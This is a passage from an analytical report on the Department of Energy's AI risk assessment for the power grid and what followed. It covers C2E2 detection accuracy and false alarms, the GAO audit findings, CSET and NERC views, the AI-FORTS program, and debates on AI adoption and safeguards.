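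DOE's Stormbreaker testbed could help settle the question the department left open in 2024. DOE says users can measure how well a language model or AI agent supports defensive tasks and how useful it would be to an attacker. Testing the same model in both roles on the same simulated equipment would show which role it performs better. This would only partly answer the question, because a testbed doesn't reproduce the months a real utility might take to install a patch. CESER's announcement of Stormbreaker included no such results.

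Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) reports that by November, DOE officials were saying AI was helping them find vulnerabilities in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another. Modeling these dependencies could be especially useful because it can show which flaws to fix first. For example, a flaw in a pumping station matters more if a power plant needs the water for cooling.

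### What 95% accuracy can hide

The best-documented of DOE's defensive tools is Cybersecurity for the Energy Edge, or C2E2, which Sandia National Laboratories is developing with money from CESER. It searches cyber and physical data for attacks on the grid and tries to locate them. The researchers first spent about two months preparing the data by hand and reached 85% accuracy in detecting threats. They then used language models to prepare the data, which cut the work to a few hours and raised accuracy to 95%, according to Sandia Lab News.

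The Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026) repeats the 95% figure. Neither account gives a false alarm rate, which is needed to judge how useful the tool would be in a control room. Real attacks are rare, so even a small error rate on harmless events can produce far more false alarms than true ones.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Assume that a detector catches 95% of attacks and also raises an alarm for 5% of harmless events. It examines 10,000 events, of which 10 are real attacks. On average it catches 9.5 of the attacks, and it raises 499.5 false alarms over the other 9,990 events. The chance that any given alarm is real is

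$$\frac{0.95 \times 10}{0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 9{,}990} = \frac{9.5}{509} \approx 1.9\%.$$

About 98% of the alarms are false. If each takes ten minutes to check, staff would need roughly 85 hours to check them all, and would probably stop taking them seriously before they finished. A detector that never raised an alarm would be more accurate, classifying about 99.9% of these events correctly, but it would miss every attack.

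Catching every attack would add only half an attack, on average, to the 9.5 already caught. Reducing false alarms would help more, but the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real. C2E2's rate may already be that low, or it may be higher than the 5% in the example. Because C2E2 can locate a threat, each alarm should at least be quicker to check.

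As of July 2026, the tool had not yet been tried at a utility. The team first wants to understand the tool's hallucinations, cases where a language model produces false data. The Department of Energy acknowledges that a hallucination could hide a real attack or cause a false alarm.

False alarms become more serious when AI responds to them. CESER is funding another Sandia project in which AI would choose and carry out responses to an attack, because attackers who use AI may move too fast for people to respond. With the numbers in the example, a system that disconnected equipment at every alarm would make about 50 unnecessary disconnections for each justified one, and could interrupt the power more often than the hackers did. A utility could reduce this danger by automating only the responses that leave the power on, such as blocking a suspicious login, and having a person decide whether to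 open a breaker.

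## How utilities, analysts and auditors responded, 2024 to 2026

News outlets covered DOE's announcements on April 29 and 30, 2024, but differed in how much they reported about the risk assessment. Hedreen (2024), writing for S&P Global, led with the danger of sabotage and devoted most of the article to risks. Hedreen highlighted DOE's concern that an AI model might prioritize economic gain over reliability, which DOE considered most dangerous when extreme weather strains the system. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, also led with the assessment but stayed close to DOE's press release.

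Other outlets blended the assessment with the documents published beside it. In the E&E News article *DOE outlines how AI will shape the grid*, Behr (2024) described a single report on AI's capabilities and risks. The benefits Behr listed included finding materials for advanced nuclear power, a subject closer to the national laboratories' report than to CESER's. Axios' *Department of Energy dives into promises and perils of AI* focused on *AI for Energy*. It mentioned possible damage to the grid in one general sentence and never named the separate risk assessment by DOE's security office.

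Utility Dive covered both reports and quoted a qualification. For some of the risks that CESER counted as manageable, mitigation would mean "funding further research on mitigation techniques," which would not immediately protect utilities.

Direct reactions from utilities are much harder to find. Utility Dive, S&P Global, Axios and MeriTalk quoted no utility or trade association on the assessment. Utility executives' many general remarks about AI since then are not responses to DOE's document. Companies had little reason to object in public because the assessment imposed no obligations, and CESER had already consulted some of them. Their silence is not evidence that they agreed with DOE or that many of them read the summary.

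### NERC's comments to DOE

NERC, the grid's reliability body, sent DOE its views on AI on April 1, 2024, four weeks before DOE released the risk assessment. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* answered a request for information for *AI for Energy*, the companion report, and is not a response to the assessment. NERC regulates utilities and does not represent them.

NERC chose to focus on AI's benefits and mentioned the risks only briefly, naming higher electricity demand and a possible need for stronger cybersecurity. It thought AI could help forecast demand, plan for extreme weather and detect intruders who avoid notice by using a network's own tools. It also considered using AI to check compliance records from more than 1,800 registered companies. NERC called its view of AI in grid operations preliminary. Its list of uses drew partly on a 2016 slide presentation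 and some AI-generated material.

NERC suggested that AI could adapt the settings of protection systems so that people would not have to change them. This fits poorly with DOE's caution, since DOE thought AI was unlikely to control such critical systems by itself in the near term.

NERC also expected AI to let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones, which would ease a shortage of skilled staff. But this could weaken the human supervision that DOE relied on as a safeguard, because an operator who needs AI to do a senior colleague's job is less likely to notice when the AI is wrong.

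### The Georgetown workshop

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown held its workshop in June 2024 and published the results in October, with funding from Microsoft. Participants came from government, think tanks, universities and industry, including energy and four other infrastructure sectors.

Crichton and colleagues at CSET prepared by reading what federal agencies had published about AI in their sectors. They called the DOE and Treasury reports "relatively comprehensive" but found the Environmental Protection Agency's material on water dated and short on detail. This was their own judgment, not the participants', and it concerned how many uses of AI DOE had covered. They did not evaluate whether DOE had judged the risks correctly.

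Many of the researchers' other sources, like DOE, did not make clear whether they meant generative or older AI, and the researchers often could not tell whether an organization was running a system in production or only trying it in a laboratory. None of the uses they collected explicitly involved generative AI in OT. They recommended that CISA's annual assessments record the type of model and its stage of deployment.

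The participants worried most about small providers, which have less money for AI and struggle to compete for people who understand it. A small utility may run old, custom-configured equipment that produces few digital records, and a model trained on the same machines elsewhere may not work on the utility's. Small providers also have little influence over industry standards, which can require more than they can afford. Crichton and colleagues nevertheless thought that small providers could "ill afford" to fall behind in using AI to detect attacks. DOE's point that avoiding AI has drawbacks therefore applies especially to small providers, which are the least able to adopt it.

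Another complaint was that guidance overlapped. NIST has separate frameworks for AI risk, cybersecurity and privacy, each with a long list of recommended practices. The cybersecurity and privacy frameworks both have a "protect" function that covers safeguards, but the AI framework does not, so a utility has to work out which security measures carry over to AI. Participants also said they lacked advice on what to do first. This complicates DOE's reliance on best practice, because a utility can have hundreds of recommended practices without knowing which to fund.

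Workshop participants also identified a mismatch between AI and the "compliance culture" of many infrastructure companies, in which a company either meets a requirement or doesn't. A rule can require a relay to trip above a certain current, and an engineer can test whether it does. Nobody can certify that a forecasting model will always be right, so a useful rule would have to set how often it may be wrong and by how much.

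These concerns came from several sectors, so they don't all represent the views of electric utilities. The report lists an electricity industry employer for only one of its 15 authors, Monty McGee of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities. It lists no employer for three others.

### What the auditors found

Between February and December 2024, GAO's auditors reviewed all 17 assessments that the agencies had sent to DHS. They drew six activities from federal guidance on risk assessment, checked the selection with experts inside and outside GAO, and scored each assessment on whether it had addressed every part of an activity, some parts or none. GAO reported these results:

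| Activity | Result across the 17 assessments |
|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 fully, 2 partially |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 fully |
| Identify potential risks | 16 partially, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | None fully |
| Identify ways to mitigate risks | 16 fully, 1 not at all |
| Match those measures to specific risks | 7 partially, 10 not at all |

Because GAO did not name the sectors, only findings that hold for all 17 assessments certainly apply to DOE's. Those findings show that DOE's interim assessment fully identified uses of AI but did not fully identify the risks, evaluate their level or match mitigation measures to them. DOE's was almost certainly among the 16 assessments that fully identified mitigation measures, since its public summary describes several and the one remaining assessment identified none. It is impossible to tell whether DOE's was among the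 seven that partly matched measures to risks or the ten that did not try.

DOE's best-known conclusion is that operators can mitigate most of the risks. To show this, an agency would need to go through the risks and say which measure reduces each one, and no agency did this fully. The conclusion may still be right, and much of it is plausible on engineering grounds, but DOE's assessment did not contain a complete argument for it.

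By the level of risk, GAO meant a measure that combines how likely an event is with how much harm it would do. Most assessments described the possible harm, but only one gave the likelihood. The following invented figures show why both are necessary. Suppose that a forecasting error costs a utility $2 million and happens once every two years, while an attack on its controllers would cost $50 million but happens once in 200 years. The expected costs are

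$$\frac{\$2\text{ million}}{2} = \$1\text{ million a year} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\$50\text{ million}}{200} = \$0.25\text{ million a year}.$$

A utility that considered only the severity of harm would spend its money on the controllers, although the forecasting error costs it four times as much on average. If AI then made attacks ten times as likely, their expected cost would rise to $2.5 million a year, and the controllers should come first. An assessment without likelihoods can't show that change, even though DOE's warning about less skilled attackers was largely a warning that attacks would become more likely.

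The agencies had reasonable excuses. They told GAO that 90 days was too short and that AI was changing too quickly for them to identify its uses easily. David Hinchman, a director at GAO, told MeriTalk that agencies had little historical data on the risks and were "just starting to keep those records". The guidance was also incomplete. In its 2023 template, CISA did not ask for likelihoods, levels of risk or which measures addressed which risks, so GAO was partly criticizing agencies for omitting things they had not been asked to include.

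With so little data, a precise probability for a new kind of attack would have been mostly guesswork. But lack of data is a weaker excuse for giving no likelihoods at all, because an agency could still have ranked its risks by likelihood and explained the order. In its revised template of August 2024, CISA suggested using percentages or rankings, though GAO found that the template still didn't fully cover likelihood.

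The audit also shows that other agencies gave warnings similar to DOE's about hostile uses of AI. According to DHS's review of the assessments, agencies consistently expected adversaries to use AI to expand and improve their existing methods. The agencies also reported that their sectors had adopted AI mainly for work that was already partly automated.

DOE sent GAO only technical comments, so there is no public DOE reply on the substance. GAO made one recommendation, that DHS fix the guidance quickly and share it with every agency. DHS agreed and expected to finish by March 31, 2025.

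### The missing update

CESER does not appear to have published either the updated assessment it had promised by the end of 2024 or an account of its planned listening sessions. It may have held the sessions privately, as agencies often do when companies discuss security. According to MeriTalk, the summary report's eight next steps also included an internal plan for managing AI's benefits and risks in the energy sector.

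President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, and with it the requirement for a yearly assessment. The revocation doesn't fully explain the missing update, because the order was still in force when CESER's own deadline passed at the end of December. CESER may have planned to release the update with its second assessment for DHS, due in January 2025, and then had no reason to finish either after the revocation. It is unclear whether DOE completed the second assessment.

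Despite the revocation, the 2021 defense act still requires DOE to assess risks to the energy sector. But that duty is general, and DOE can meet it without producing a separate document on AI or publishing anything. The 2025 study by Stewart and colleagues covers some of the same topics, but it came from a different part of the department and isn't the promised update.

DHS's work on the guidance has also stalled. GAO still listed the recommendation as open in 2026. DHS said that a March 2025 executive order had led to a review of infrastructure policy and paused implementation of a related security memorandum. As of February 2026, DHS expected to finish by March 31, 2027, two years later than first planned. Agencies that assess AI risks before then may be using guidance with the gaps GAO identified in 2024.

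### AI-FORTS

CESER returned to the subject through research funding. It issued its first strategic plan in February 2026, according to *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. SecurityWeek's *DoE Publishes 5-Year Energy Security Plan* reports that CESER aims to complete two new security technologies a year for companies to adopt. One program supporting this goal is Artificial Intelligence for Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems (AI-FORTS).

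The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* page divides the program into three pillars, which closely match what DOE discussed in 2024:

| DOE's 2024 subject | Closest part of AI-FORTS |
|---|---|
| Hostile applications of AI | "Secure From AI": defending energy systems against attackers who use AI |
| AI for detecting malicious events | "Secure With AI": better detection and response |
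| Adversarial attacks against AI | "Secure AI": hardening the AI that energy systems use |
| Compromise of the AI software supply chain | No pillar of its own |
| Unintentional failure modes | No pillar of its own |

The page credits President Trump's AI policies and doesn't mention the 2024 assessment, so the resemblance doesn't prove that one led to the other. Anyone who divides up AI and security may arrive at similar categories, as CISA did in 2023. Still, the same office ran both efforts, and its view of the security problems seems to have changed little between administrations.

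Ordinary failures are less prominent in AI-FORTS than they were in the assessment. The program's stated aims include trustworthy AI, but its "Secure AI" pillar covers attacks on AI systems. Hardening a battery controller against hackers, for example, wouldn't stop it from selling power just before an emergency. CESER does use its Mjölnir testbed to examine how models perform when something fails.

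CESER has funded four AI-FORTS projects led by Sandia, and one of them could supply some of the evidence that GAO found missing. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* (2026) describes STAISYS, in which researchers will put AI into emulated energy systems, simulate attacks on it and estimate the effects and their uncertainty statistically. This would help estimate the harm an attack could cause, but its likelihood would remain difficult to estimate because a simulation can't show how often somebody will attempt it.

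Besides Sandia's automated-response project, CyPhyAI, CESER is funding CALYPSO, a tool to help people make decisions. CALYPSO is meant to explain the causes of a threat and show operators the AI's confidence level, with a person in the loop.

### Adoption and safeguards

Analysts disagree about how much the grid already depends on AI. In September 2025, Joseph Majkut and Leslie Abrahams argued in CSIS's *AI for the Grid* that AI tools for electricity were promising but "remain at the pilot stage". They cited an international survey in which 70% of grid operators used AI to manage and plan assets, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as forecasting demand. They referred readers to CESER's assessment for the risks and wanted NIST to help develop standards for judging whether an AI tool is reliable enough for the grid.

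Majkut and Abrahams saw the lack of safeguards as one reason for slow adoption. Utilities and their regulators avoid risk, and without a shared way to test a tool, many will not trust it with anything important. On this view, standards would speed up the use of AI as well as make it safer.

Fifteen months later, in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) reached the more worrying conclusion that AI was rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure and that adoption was outpacing the ability to guard against its risks. They compared this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats they still struggle with. They wanted immediate safeguards because removing or redesigning AI would cost far more once companies depended on it.

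Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, argued in September that industrial companies were adopting AI faster than they were improving security monitoring (Lee, 2026, *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*). Dragos sells such monitoring, so Lee has a commercial interest in this view. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, called for US policy on AI security to make the resilience of physical operations a central aim. It made 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration.

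The two think tanks disagree less than they seem to, because Majkut and Abrahams wrote about the grid in 2025, while Pendleton and colleagues wrote about all critical infrastructure after another year of rapid progress in AI. The evidence that safeguards are late is strong, since DHS has not yet completed the guidance it promised for early 2025. The evidence on adoption is weaker, because nobody has published a count of the AI systems that run American grid equipment.

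Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to gradually replace human workers in infrastructure, leaving fewer chances for people to step in or reverse a decision. In 2024, NERC had listed needing fewer or less skilled staff as a possible benefit of AI. A utility that staffs itself this way will have fewer people able to provide the human supervision that DOE's reassurance depended on.
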